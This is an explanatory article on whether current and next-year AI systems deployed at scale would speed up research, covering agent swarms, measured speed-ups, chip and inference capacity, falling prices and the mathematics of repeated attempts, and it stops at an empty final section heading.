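# Do near-term AI systems deployed at scale produce significant research progress?

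## What does it mean to say that AI deployed at scale would speed up research?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems built on large language models now do parts of the work of research, such as searching the literature, writing and running code, analysing data, drafting papers and proving theorems. Some economists, scientists and AI developers argue that current models, or those due within about a year, would bring large gains in science and engineering if enough copies worked at once. A company with spare chips can start a thousand more copies of a model in an afternoon, but a university cannot hire a thousand more number theorists next month because that many are not available. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026) argues in *A golden age of science is coming* that the supply of trained human brains limited the number of researchers until this year, and that anyone who builds chips and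 data centres can now add more. As Smith acknowledges, this is true only if an AI system can do a researcher's job, and most of the dispute is about whether it can.

People and institutions are already making plans that depend on whether AI will speed up research. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A doctoral student who starts this winter will probably graduate after that date. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) of Purdue University point out that institutions take years to change while models change within months, so a curriculum or review policy designed around today's models will take effect after newer ones have replaced them. The question matters even more if AI speeds up AI research in particular. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI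 R&D Acceleration*, a study from the evaluation group METR, mentions economic models in which automation compresses many years of AI progress into months.

### Three claims that often run together

"AI will speed up research" can mean any of the following:

1. Today's models, with no further improvement, would speed up research a great deal if people used them widely (the frozen-model claim).
2. Models expected within about twelve months would do so (the next-year claim).
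3. Deployment itself improves the models, because the work, money and data that come from running AI at scale feed into more capable successors.

The frozen-model claim is about what would happen if every developer stopped training new models now. People would still find new uses for the old ones and buy more chips to run them on. Gusev and Bernal Neira, who got some of their own results from a model that had been public for almost two months, conclude that agents could still do a large part of ordinary theoretical research if capability stopped improving today.

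The next-year claim is logically weaker. If today's models are enough, next year's will be too, because they will almost certainly be at least as good. But the claim needs a different kind of support, because the public has not yet used those models. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*前OpenAI研究员改口*, 2026), the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Someone could accept that forecast and still think the models of December 2026 will be too unreliable to matter much.

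The third claim is about a loop in which AI helps to improve AI, and it can be true or false independently of the other two. AI could speed up the writing of AI software, and so produce better models, while biology and materials science went on at their old pace. Wide use of a fixed model can speed up research only as far as extra copies and better habits of use allow, but if the models also improve, the pace could keep rising. Smith's essay moves from chips that add researchers to a "self-reinforcing economic cycle" in which discoveries fund more AI, but evidence for the first is not evidence for the second.

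### Agents, tokens and the other basic terms

A language model on its own produces text in reply to text. An agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop so that it can carry out long tasks. The model chooses an action, a program executes it, and the model reads the result and chooses again. If a user asks for a cheap train to Lyon, a chatbot lists some options, whereas an agent opens the booking site, compares fares, buys the ticket and checks that the confirmation arrived. In research, the tools might be a literature search, a code interpreter and a simulation package.

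An agent swarm is a large group of agents that work on one problem or field, usually dividing the work among themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a swarm of about ten thousand agents had worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of air and water. The agents produced a proof that the equations can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Formalising the proof and verifying it in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, took another 17 hours.

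Models read and write in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word, so a 90,000-word novel is about 120,000 tokens. Gusev and Bernal Neira put the output of the Navier–Stokes run at about 130 billion tokens, the length of about a million such novels. Writing them took inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model. Unlike the compute used for training, which is needed up front, inference compute grows the more the model is used.

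Deployment volume is the amount of AI work being run, measured in agents, hours, tokens or money. For example, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026, according to Fortune (2026). This ratio measures effort, which may or may not have achieved much.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which timed human experts on software and research tasks and compared models' success on them. If a plumber needs two hours to replace a boiler valve, and a robot succeeds at jobs of that length half the time, the robot's horizon for plumbing is two hours, however long the robot itself takes. A model's horizon also depends on the kind of task. In early 2026, METR (2026) put one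 leading model's horizon for making real coffee at about two minutes, and noted that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

A capabilities index combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into a single score. The research group Epoch AI publishes one called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). An index lets researchers compare models across years, even after the older tests have become too easy. However, a ten-point gain does not correspond to any fixed increase in how useful a model is in a laboratory.

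As of December 2026, public models are strongest where a computer can check the answer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that those skills are becoming harder to measure. Gusev and Bernal Neira list September scores of 98% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 88% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a recent set of research-level mathematics problems. On 70 tasks from real scientific workflows, the two models scored 65% and 53%. Both now have newer versions. Models are weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

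### Research output and research progress

Research output is the countable products of research, such as papers, proofs, code changes and experiments run. Research progress means new results that turn out to be correct and useful, or a measured improvement in what a field can do. If a swarm of AI systems writes a thousand correct proofs over a weekend and nobody reads them, output rises by a thousand but progress barely changes. A single theorem adds only one to output, but it adds far more progress than those thousand proofs if people in neighbouring fields use it within a year to settle questions of their own.

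In one case, AI agents produced work faster than researchers could review it. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave swarms of off-the-shelf agents a scope, some papers and an instruction to keep going, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced a collection of notes, drafts and formal proofs that the two researchers estimated would take them months to review. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but it is unknown how much of the remaining output is progress.

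Computer code gives a rough idea of how much a count can shrink on the way. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that this is almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what the figure might amount to. Assume that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and that everything else (thinking, reading, meetings) goes no faster than it did. A standard economic model, the Cobb–Douglas production function, then gives

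$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

as the labour uplift, meaning how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. But AI research also runs on computing power for experiments, and faster researchers do not bring more of that with them. Kwa borrows an estimate from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, in which labour counts for 0.55 of the result and compute for 0.45. With compute held fixed, the overall speed-up is

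$$2.83^{0.55} \approx 1.8.$$

On this estimate, eight times as much code produces a little under twice the progress. If AI also writes wordier code for the same function, Kwa's correction lowers the labour uplift to about 2, which by the same formula gives an overall speed-up of roughly 1.5. The exponents are guesses and others at METR disagree with the modelling, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but it is harder to dispute that the speed-up is much smaller than the eightfold increase in code.

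### How much faster is "significant"?

A research speedup can be expressed as a multiple of a field's pace over the past several years. At 1.1, 2 or 10 times that pace, one year would bring as much progress as 1.1, 2 or 10 years at the earlier pace.

At a speedup of 1.1, a field makes as much progress in twelve months as it used to make in a little over thirteen. It is about five weeks ahead after one year and one year ahead after a decade. Across all of science, this speedup would be worth a great deal of money, but people working in the field would be unlikely to notice it within a year, and the measurements described below are too coarse to detect it.

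At a speed-up of 2, a field makes two years' worth of progress in one year. This is a natural threshold for "significant", because people in the field would notice it and a decent measurement could detect it. One part of AI research may already have reached it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's version of the ECI at 1.9 times the earlier rate.

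If AI made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has predicted roughly this for biology, with 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* cites his forecast alongside other developers' promises. At that pace, ordinary scientific processes such as journal publication could not keep up. Journals have typically taken nine to eighteen months to publish a submitted paper, and in that time the field would make 7.5 to 15 years of progress at the old rate.

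These multiples apply to whole fields. Some estimates for single pieces of work are much larger. Early users of Kosmos, a research system that Blekhman discusses, estimated that it does six months of research in a day. That is a multiple of about 180, and no whole field has sped up by anything close to that. Kosmos may speed up only a small part of the whole job, or the users may have misjudged how long the work would have taken them.

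### What kinds of evidence there are

The evidence comes as single results, measured rates and forecasts.

A single result, such as the Navier–Stokes proof, is enough to show that AI systems can do a certain thing. It doesn't show how often they succeed, because failed attempts usually go unreported. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe an exception, a partly automated screening of 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The system flagged 212 candidate solutions. Of the 200 that graders assessed, 63 were correct and 13 meaningful, and most were rediscoveries of known results. An announcement of only the best solution would have been true but would have left out the other 699 problems.

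Measured rates of speedup come from trials that time people with and without AI, surveys, and the slope of a capabilities index. Surveys are the weakest of these. Kwa recounts a METR trial from early 2025 in which programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's staff put their own gain from a 2026 model at four times, while Greenblatt estimated about 1.6. Trials can underestimate the gain. When METR repeated its experiment, the trial missed some of the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI, so METR (2026) treats the new result as a probable lower bound. The figure of 1.9 for Anthropic has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and covers one company and mostly well-specified tasks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR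 found most informative. Even sound measurements of individuals may not apply to a whole field. *Could AI slow science?* argues that scientists can each benefit from AI while science as a whole does not.

The claim about next year has to rest on forecasts, since nobody can run a trial on a model that does not exist. Within about a year, forecasts proved too low for the best result and too high for everyday research work. In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) predicted "very small discoveries" by AI in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. Ten months later, the company's own agents had produced the Navier–Stokes proof. However, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google report from their internal work, and found the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long at an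 80% success rate.

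## Why might models that already exist be enough?

The frozen-model claim depends on how much more research people could get out of existing models. Supporters argue that people use only a small part of what today's models can do, that most science consists of small steps agents can already take, that the literature is full of combinations nobody has tried, and that AI can do some things no group of people can.

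The best-known predictions about AI and science concerned systems that did not yet exist. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", in which a virtual biologist designs experiments, directs people or robots to run them and invents new methods. He guessed that such AI would make major discoveries in biology at least ten times as frequent. He doubted that it could fit a century of progress into one year, because cells take days to grow and some experiments can't start until others have finished. His tenfold figure assumes AI that does nearly everything a biologist does, so it doesn't apply to models that do less.

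In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the nearer-term prediction that 2026 would probably bring systems that can "figure out novel insights". The Navier–Stokes proof shows that he was right in mathematics. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 he was telling a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", meaning the point at which AI surpasses people. The systems he predicted in 2025 now exist, so the frozen-model claim includes them.

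### People use little of what the models can do

OpenAI calls the unused part a "capability overhang". OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. In OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), which came out three days earlier, the gap is between what AI can do and the value people get from it. Applied to research, the argument runs as follows:

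1. Today's models can do much more than most users ask of them.
2. Users could close that gap without a new model, by learning new habits and reorganising their work.
3. Researchers who closed it would make much faster progress.
4. So today's models could speed up research a great deal.

OpenAI's figures are mainly relevant to the first premise. The company compared how many reasoning tokens subscribers on the same ChatGPT plan used. A model writes these tokens while it works out an answer. Heavy users (the 95th percentile) used seven times as many as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many. Even among people with paid business accounts, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had never used reasoning.

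But reasoning tokens measure effort, and OpenAI concedes that they are an imperfect proxy. Someone who wants a recipe doesn't need seven times the reasoning. If heavy users have harder problems, a typical user would gain little from copying their habits. The figures also cover ChatGPT subscribers, not scientists specifically, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in people using its models more. Osborne (2026), who heads the company's programme for governments, announced the findings in *How countries can end the capability overhang*.

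For research, the most informative cases are those where the model stayed the same and the system around it changed. Gusev and Bernal Neira compare two systems that used Claude Opus 4.8. One was an agent that worked for six days from the same starting point as two human teams who were preparing conference papers. Experts rejected both of its papers. The other was ScientistTwo, a Google research pipeline whose papers human reviewers judged to be on a par with accepted ones. The better system explains some of the difference, but it is hard to know how much, because the tasks were different, ScientistTwo's came with programs that scored each attempt, and Google ran the evaluation itself.

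Gusev and Bernal Neira believe they held their agents back. In early 2026 they built several generations of tools that kept a scientist closely involved, and got no substantial results. When they dropped the tools and told the agents to keep working, they had results within a day. However, the earliest of the runs without the tools used a model released in July. They never gave the same simple instructions to the models of early 2026, so part of the improvement may have come from a better model.

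### Most research is incremental

Gusev and Bernal Neira make a different argument that requires no hidden abilities:

1. Most scientific progress comes from small, sound steps that extend known results.
2. Current agents can already take such steps in theoretical fields.
3. Anyone who can pay for the computing can run more agents.
4. So more agents of the present kind would bring more progress, even if none of them ever had a brilliant idea.

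The historian of science Thomas Kuhn called such work normal science. For example, one of the drafts their agents wrote replaces a general bound on the length of the path that certain optimisation algorithms follow with an exact constant for particular cases. Few people will need that constant, but plenty of published papers contribute about as much.

The first premise is the weak point, because most progress need not be incremental even though most papers are. Amodei estimates that biology makes about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. He says a tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that making them takes rare skill. If so, a hundred thousand competent but ordinary virtual biologists would mostly speed up the rest of the field's progress.

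How much that would help depends on whether the small steps can go ahead on their own. Suppose that each kind of work contributes half of a field's progress and that agents make the small steps ten times faster. If the two contributions simply add up, the field moves at

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 = 5.5$$

times its old pace. But small steps may run out until the next big discovery opens up new ones, as the gene-editing tool CRISPR did. Then the field has to alternate between the two. If each used to take half of the time, the speed-up is

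$$\frac{1}{0.5/10 + 0.5} \approx 1.8.$$

Amodei's view of biology fits the lower figure better, since he thinks nearly everything else in the field follows from the major discoveries. In *Superintelligence is already here, today* (early 2026), Noah Smith argues instead that many incremental results can add up to a large technological gain, and that a breakthrough sometimes turns out to need an obscure theorem. Both are probably right about some fields. An engineer can use a slightly better algorithm the same week, but a cell biologist may have to wait years for a microscope powerful enough to show the relevant structure.

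The evidence for the second premise comes from a few theoretical fields and from output that people have mostly not reviewed. If AI progress halted, Gusev and Bernal Neira would keep this premise but drop their forecast that agents will move far ahead of people. They also expect output would keep growing for a while after a halt, partly because the price of a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of about five to ten a year. But some of that fall comes from newer, smaller models that match older ones, and a true freeze would end that part.

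### The literature is full of untried combinations

Many discoveries join two things that people already knew. Amodei gives the example of CRISPR, which is part of the immune system of bacteria. Biologists first noticed it in the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. Amodei thinks someone better at connecting existing knowledge could make hundreds of such discoveries. If he is right, and current models can read well enough to notice the connections, running them continuously could uncover many of these discoveries without a more intelligent model.

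A small calculation shows why people have left so many combinations untried. A field with 10,000 papers has

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 9{,}999}{2} \approx 50 \text{ million}$$

pairs of papers. One person who judged a pair every minute, without sleeping, would need 95 years to get through them. Ten thousand agents working at the same speed would need about three and a half days. If only one pair in 10,000 deserved an experiment, the agents would hand over a list of 5,000 experiments, and someone would have to run them.

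The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Smith's essay, says AI can already take 20 techniques and try each of them on 1,000 problems to see which problems they solve. People don't work like that, because most of the 20,000 attempts would be dull and would fail. In mathematics, a failed attempt uses only computing time, and a computer can often check a successful one.

There is plenty of evidence that good research often has this form. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an analysis of almost 18 million papers, in which the most cited ones combined conventional knowledge with an unusual pairing of earlier work. But that finding is about successful papers, so we can't infer from it what share of unusual pairings succeed, and the share may be tiny. In one search they describe, a system drew about 6,500 candidate problems from 51,000 papers, and automated grading selected 77 results, or 1.2%. Experts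 reviewed only fifteen of those, and one later proved to be already known.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, treat this kind of search as the main thing AI offers science. They write the productivity of research as a product of four terms,

$$\omega = \alpha \cdot \beta \cdot \gamma \cdot \delta,$$

which stand for productivity in finding questions, generating ideas, designing tests and carrying tests out. Because the terms multiply, doubling β doubles the whole if nothing else changes. But if a flood of mediocre ideas then halved the productivity of testing, the gain would vanish. They also assume that human judgement will remain necessary where data are sparse.

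In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* (2026), the sociologist of science Harry Collins doubts that search can produce genuine discoveries at the frontier. He accepts that computers can make discoveries in closed spaces, with clean data or fixed rules, including some that people could never make. But he argues that frontier science also requires scientists to agree on what counts as data and to invent words for problems nobody foresaw, and that a machine outside their community can't take part in that. Even if he is right, the argument from untried combinations largely holds. Scientists have already sorted and named the material in published papers, so searching it is close to searching a closed space. His objection applies more to the hope that today's models could open up a new field.

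### AI can do things that no group of people can

In *Superintelligence is already here, today*, Smith argues that a language model adds roughly human-level reading and reasoning to what computers could already do. The combination can read a whole literature within minutes, follow many specialities at once and work through the night. He concludes that existing AI is already superintelligent in some respects, even if its judgement never becomes better than a thoughtful person's.

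In his October essay, Smith extends this comparison to groups of researchers. A thousand specialists may know everything in the literature between them, but each needs decades of training, and the one who holds half of an answer may never meet the one who holds the other half. Additional copies of a model are as good as the first, whereas a growing research sector may draw in less able people. Smith cites an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that this selection has lowered the average ability of American researchers by between 37% and 53%.

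A theoretical physicist who commented on the earlier essay says he asks a model whether a concept from his field exists in other disciplines, and it lists the names they use for it. That could save a researcher from reinventing a method that engineers have used for thirty years.

A model that can read thousands of papers may still miss the one that matters. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention a test of literature discovery in which models found fewer than a tenth of the hard targets. Those models are now out of date, and newer ones may do much better, but a better model would not help with papers behind a paywall. Being superhuman at some parts of research also doesn't guarantee superhuman research, because the other parts can still limit progress. For example, an agent that reads 10,000 papers in a morning may still choose a bad question. Smith wrote in early 2026 that it was not yet clear whether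 AI was supercharging science, and in October he called the latest successes minor and preliminary.

### Two arguments that the effect will be small

The economist Daron Acemoglu expected much less, estimating in a 2024 paper that AI would raise total economic output by at most 0.9% over ten years. Agrawal and colleagues contrast this with the forecasts of Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and point out that these three benefit from optimism when they raise money. Acemoglu left out the possibility that AI would transform how scientists work because he thought such a large change unlikely within ten years, so his figure is not evidence that the effect on science will be small. He wrote before AI had solved any famous open problem, and his assumption now looks doubtful in mathematics, though it could still prove right for science as a whole.

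In early 2025, sceptics of automated AI research argued that models short of general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as people) could at most double the pace of research. They expected these models to speed up routine engineering but not to replace the judgement of senior researchers, who have to pick the few ideas that deserve a large and expensive training run. They also argued that tricks that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, and that large experiments have to wait for chips.

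In general, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest stays as it was, the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a very large factor *s*, the overall speedup approaches 1/(1 − *p*). A limit of two means that AI can't speed up half of the work. If it could speed up 90%, the limit would be ten. Opponents replied that engineering makes up most of the labour and that companies would gladly pay for thousands of fast engineers.

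The sceptics also held that no language model had ever originated an innovation, which is no longer true. Their limit of two is still consistent with METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic, although the estimate's confidence interval extends above two and the gain may have causes other than AI labour.

### Why the claim is hard to test

Nobody knows the upper limit of what an existing model can do. Getting the best performance out of a model, which researchers call elicitation, involves better prompts, better tools, longer running times and additional training. This takes years, and developers replace their flagship models every few months. By the time anyone has learned to use a model well, a better one is available and there is little reason to continue with the old one.

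The last models that researchers explored thoroughly were probably much smaller than today's, such as the image classifier ResNet-50 from 2015 and the language model BERT from 2018. Thousands of people spent years adapting them to different tasks. Researchers haven't done the same with later models, and large gains can go undiscovered for a long time. For example, reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, reached the public only in late 2024, about two years after ChatGPT.

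Strong versions of the claim that existing models are enough are very hard to refute. Suppose someone says that today's best models could automate 95% of current AI research tasks if a strong team worked on them for four years, with a tenth of the computing power used in their original training. A failed six-month attempt would not refute this, and no company will spend four years on a model that its competitors have overtaken. Trends in how much elicitation has helped earlier models could narrow the range of plausible answers. But the difficulty of refuting the claim doesn't make it likely to be true. The claim also allows further training, so part of the gain would come from improving the model rather than from using it more widely.

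A fair test would keep the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) fixed and let people improve everything else for a year or more. A model with downloadable weights would be the best choice, because no company could update or withdraw it halfway through. Before the test starts, scientists in a field would list open problems they want solved, and a lottery would assign each problem either to teams with a large budget for AI agents or to teams that work without AI. Judges who don't know which team produced each result would then decide whether it is correct and new. The hours people spend on checking would count against the teams with agents.

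The test would also have to be large. Suppose teams without AI solve 10 out of 100 problems in a year. With a twofold speed-up, teams with AI would solve 20. Chance alone typically shifts the gap between two such groups by about five problems, so a gap of ten would be just large enough to notice. Detecting a 1.1-fold speed-up by the same standard would take about 7,500 problems per group. Repeating the test with ten times as many agents would show whether more deployment of the same model still helps. Solved problems are only research output, so measuring progress would also require counting, a few years later, how many of the solutions other researchers had used.

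## How much research labour can AI supply, and what does each extra agent add?

Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips companies have sold and how many agents those chips could run, so we can roughly estimate how many hours of work AI can supply. How much the ten-thousandth agent adds to the work of the other 9,999 is much less certain. It depends on the problem, how alike the agents are, and who checks their answers.

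### How many agents can the world's chips run?

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Public data on computing capacity are patchy, so Epoch AI estimates sales from earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' coverage (*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*). Growth may have slowed slightly further since 2024, but Epoch AI found no statistically significant slowdown. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

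The capacity to run agents has grown faster than that. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that it rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power rose 2.6-fold. The two differ because, for every token a model writes, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, along with stored results for everything the agent has read so far. In a long session the chip often spends more time waiting for memory than calculating. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore compares chips by their memory and the links between chips as well as by their arithmetic speed. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), Nvidia's GB300 counts for about 25 of the older H100 chips on agentic work, although its arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. Li combined these scores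 with the sales data to get the 4.6-fold estimate. The scores come from modelled workloads, so the estimate is less certain than the sales figures.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, turn hardware into a number of agents. They start from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits how many AI chips factories can make. They convert the shipments for 2025 through 2027 into a number of GB300-equivalent chips, then multiply by the number of agents that one such chip can run at once. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives the result as about 30 to 170 million agents running at the same time on frontier models. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, so it puts in the hours of

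$$\frac{168}{40} = 4.2$$

full-time employees. Before rounding, that comes to between 140 and 720 million employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. If the same chips ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, they could support about 1.9 billion agents. Some of the chips will start work later than this, because companies still have to build data centres to put them in.

The number of agents also depends on how fast each one has to run. In a test that the benchmarking group MLCommons published in November 2026, a system of Nvidia's Rubin chips served 1,536 requests at once, at about 32 tokens a second each. A system of the same class serving only five requests gave each one 161 tokens a second, but its total output was about 800 tokens a second, compared with about 49,000 for the first system. Many slow agents get far more done in a search through thousands of separate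 problems, but a few fast ones might finish sooner on a proof in which every step needs the one before.

Better software also adds capacity, even with the same chips and model. Nexithon Technologies describe a trial in which the companies WEKA and Nebius ran 512 coding sessions on eight chips. When the system relied on the chips' own memory, 60% of its reading work went on text it had processed earlier in the session. Saving the results of that processing in shared storage raised output per chip-hour 3.7-fold. This gain counts towards the frozen-model claim because it required no training.

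Most of the agents will do something other than research. If 1% of them did research, they would work as many hours as 1.4 to 7.2 million full-time employees. UNESCO counted about 8.9 million full-time-equivalent researchers worldwide in 2018. So a very small share of the chips could add many hours of research, though this comparison doesn't measure how valuable those hours would be.

Whether research gets even 1% depends on how much other users will pay. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected a shortage of computing power soon if trends continued, particularly for the long sessions that agents need. People who wanted the best models would pay more, and everyday users would move to smaller ones. By October, Li and Bye were also considering a glut. If only a fifth of the chips served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would take in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, but at their recent growth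 rate the leading developers would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows faster than it has, prices will have to fall or chips will stand idle, and either would help a university that wants to run a thousand agents.

### How fast is the price of a given ability falling?

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell by about 47% a quarter. After four quarters, a buyer pays

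$$0.53^4 \approx 0.08$$

of the original price, which is a 13-fold fall in a year. For example, a score of 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost $0.0004. Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, by 66% a quarter, and about half as fast two years later.

Other ways of measuring give a much smaller fall. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, matched about 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models with benchmark scores, and estimated how prices changed for a constant level of quality. They fell by 0.73 log points a year, or

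$$1 - e^{-0.73} \approx 52\%.$$

The gap is probably due in part to Roodman and Bye looking only at the cheapest model that reaches a score, whereas Zhu uses prices from across the market, including models that are no longer good value. Zhu's index is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those with signs of contamination (their questions may have leaked into training data) moves it by 0.49 log points a year, two thirds of the whole decline.

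Zhu found that the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more and more tokens, which cancelled out the drop in price per token. This finding matters more for research because a laboratory wants finished analyses, and it can't assume that next year's budget will buy 13 times as many of them.

### What did the 88-hour run amount to?

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run gives a sense of these quantities on a single problem. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours:

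$$10{,}000 \times 88 = 880{,}000 \text{ agent-hours}$$

$$\frac{880{,}000}{2{,}000} = 440 \text{ working years}$$

A department of 44 mathematicians would take ten years to work the same number of hours. The chips shipped through 2027 could run between 3,000 and 17,000 swarms of this size at once, if OpenAI's internal model needs no more hardware than the public models in Epoch's estimate.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, or

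$$\frac{130 \text{ billion}}{880{,}000} \approx 148{,}000$$

tokens per agent-hour. That is about 41 tokens a second, or 110,000 words an hour, and no mathematician writes a long novel's worth of mathematics every hour.

OpenAI has not published what the run cost. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate that a customer paying list prices would have spent between several million and about ten million dollars. Much of the uncertainty comes from how much text the agents read, since providers charge for input as well as output and discount text they have already processed. The estimate also includes a guess that the computing cost OpenAI about one million dollars. An agent-hour would then have cost OpenAI about $1.14 and a customer up to $11.40. For a working year of 2,000 hours, that is between $2,300 and $23,000, well below the salary of a postdoctoral researcher in a rich country.

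But an agent-hour measures only how long a program ran, so the agents did not necessarily do 440 years of mathematics in under four days. An agent may have spent the hour on an idea that 50 others had already tried, or waiting for a calculation to finish. Mathematicians waste hours too, but they remember what they learned from a failed approach when they start the next problem, whereas an agent starting a new session usually has only the notes that earlier agents left.

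The order of the work also matters. A mathematician with 440 years could spend the first ten inventing a theory and the next ten finding out what it is good for. Ten thousand agents running in parallel for 88 hours supply many hours of work, but any chain of discoveries in which each depends on the one before has to fit into those 88 hours. Agents that work faster than humans can fit more of the chain into that time, which can make an agent-hour worth much more than a human hour.

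Counting completed tasks gives a better conversion. Suppose that a task takes a person eight hours, that an agent needs half an hour per attempt, and that half of its attempts succeed. In one hour of running time, the agent makes two attempts and completes one task, which saves eight hours of human work. If someone has to spend an hour checking each attempt, the net saving is six hours. Now suppose that the task is harder and only 5% of attempts succeed. The agent still makes two attempts, but on average it saves

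$$2 \times 0.05 \times 8 = 0.8$$

hours, and the checking still takes two. The team would be better off without it.

### How much do repeated tries help?

A low success rate is less of a problem if agents can keep trying and a computer can recognise a correct answer. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that *k* of them all fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times, so the chance of at least one success is

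$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If one attempt in a thousand at a hard problem succeeds (*p* = 0.001), the chance of solving it is 9.5% with 100 attempts, 63% with 1,000, and 99.995% with 10,000. Enough agents will therefore almost always solve a problem that a single agent rarely solves. Much of the hope for large deployments of existing models rests on this calculation.

Returns on any single problem shrink quickly. The first thousand attempts raise the chance of a solution by 63 percentage points, and the next nine thousand add only 37. A field that wants as many results as possible should therefore spread its attempts across many problems of similar value. Ten thousand attempts will solve about one problem if they all go to the same one, an average of 6.3 if they are split evenly among ten problems, and 9.5 if they are split among a hundred. An AI company that wants to prove a famous theorem will still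 put all its attempts into that one problem.

### What if the agents all fail in the same way?

The formula assumes that attempts fail independently. But copies of one model have the same weights, so if one copy lacks an idea needed to solve the problem, the others may well lack it too.

To see how much this matters, suppose that the model has no chance at all on 90% of problems, and a 1% chance per attempt on the other 10%. Over all the problems, one attempt still succeeds one time in a thousand:

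$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001.$$

A benchmark that allowed one attempt per problem could not tell this model from one with a chance of 0.001 on everything. But after 1,000 attempts at a random problem, the chance of a solution is 10%, compared with 63% under independence, and after 10,000 attempts it is still 10%. Here is how many problems each model would solve, on average, with 10,000 attempts in total:

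| Problems | Attempts at each | Solved if attempts are independent | Solved if 90% of problems are out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 6.3 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.5 | 6.3 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Gaps that all the agents share do the most harm when the whole swarm works on one problem. Real models are presumably somewhere between these two cases, with a chance of success that varies from problem to problem and is tiny for some. People can make the attempts more different by mixing models from several developers or by giving each group of agents a different starting idea. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that an Anthropic model generated more than 600 initial ideas when it worked on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function in August 2026. A long list helps only if the ideas differ in substance, and it will not include any idea the model cannot form.

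### What if the checker makes mistakes?

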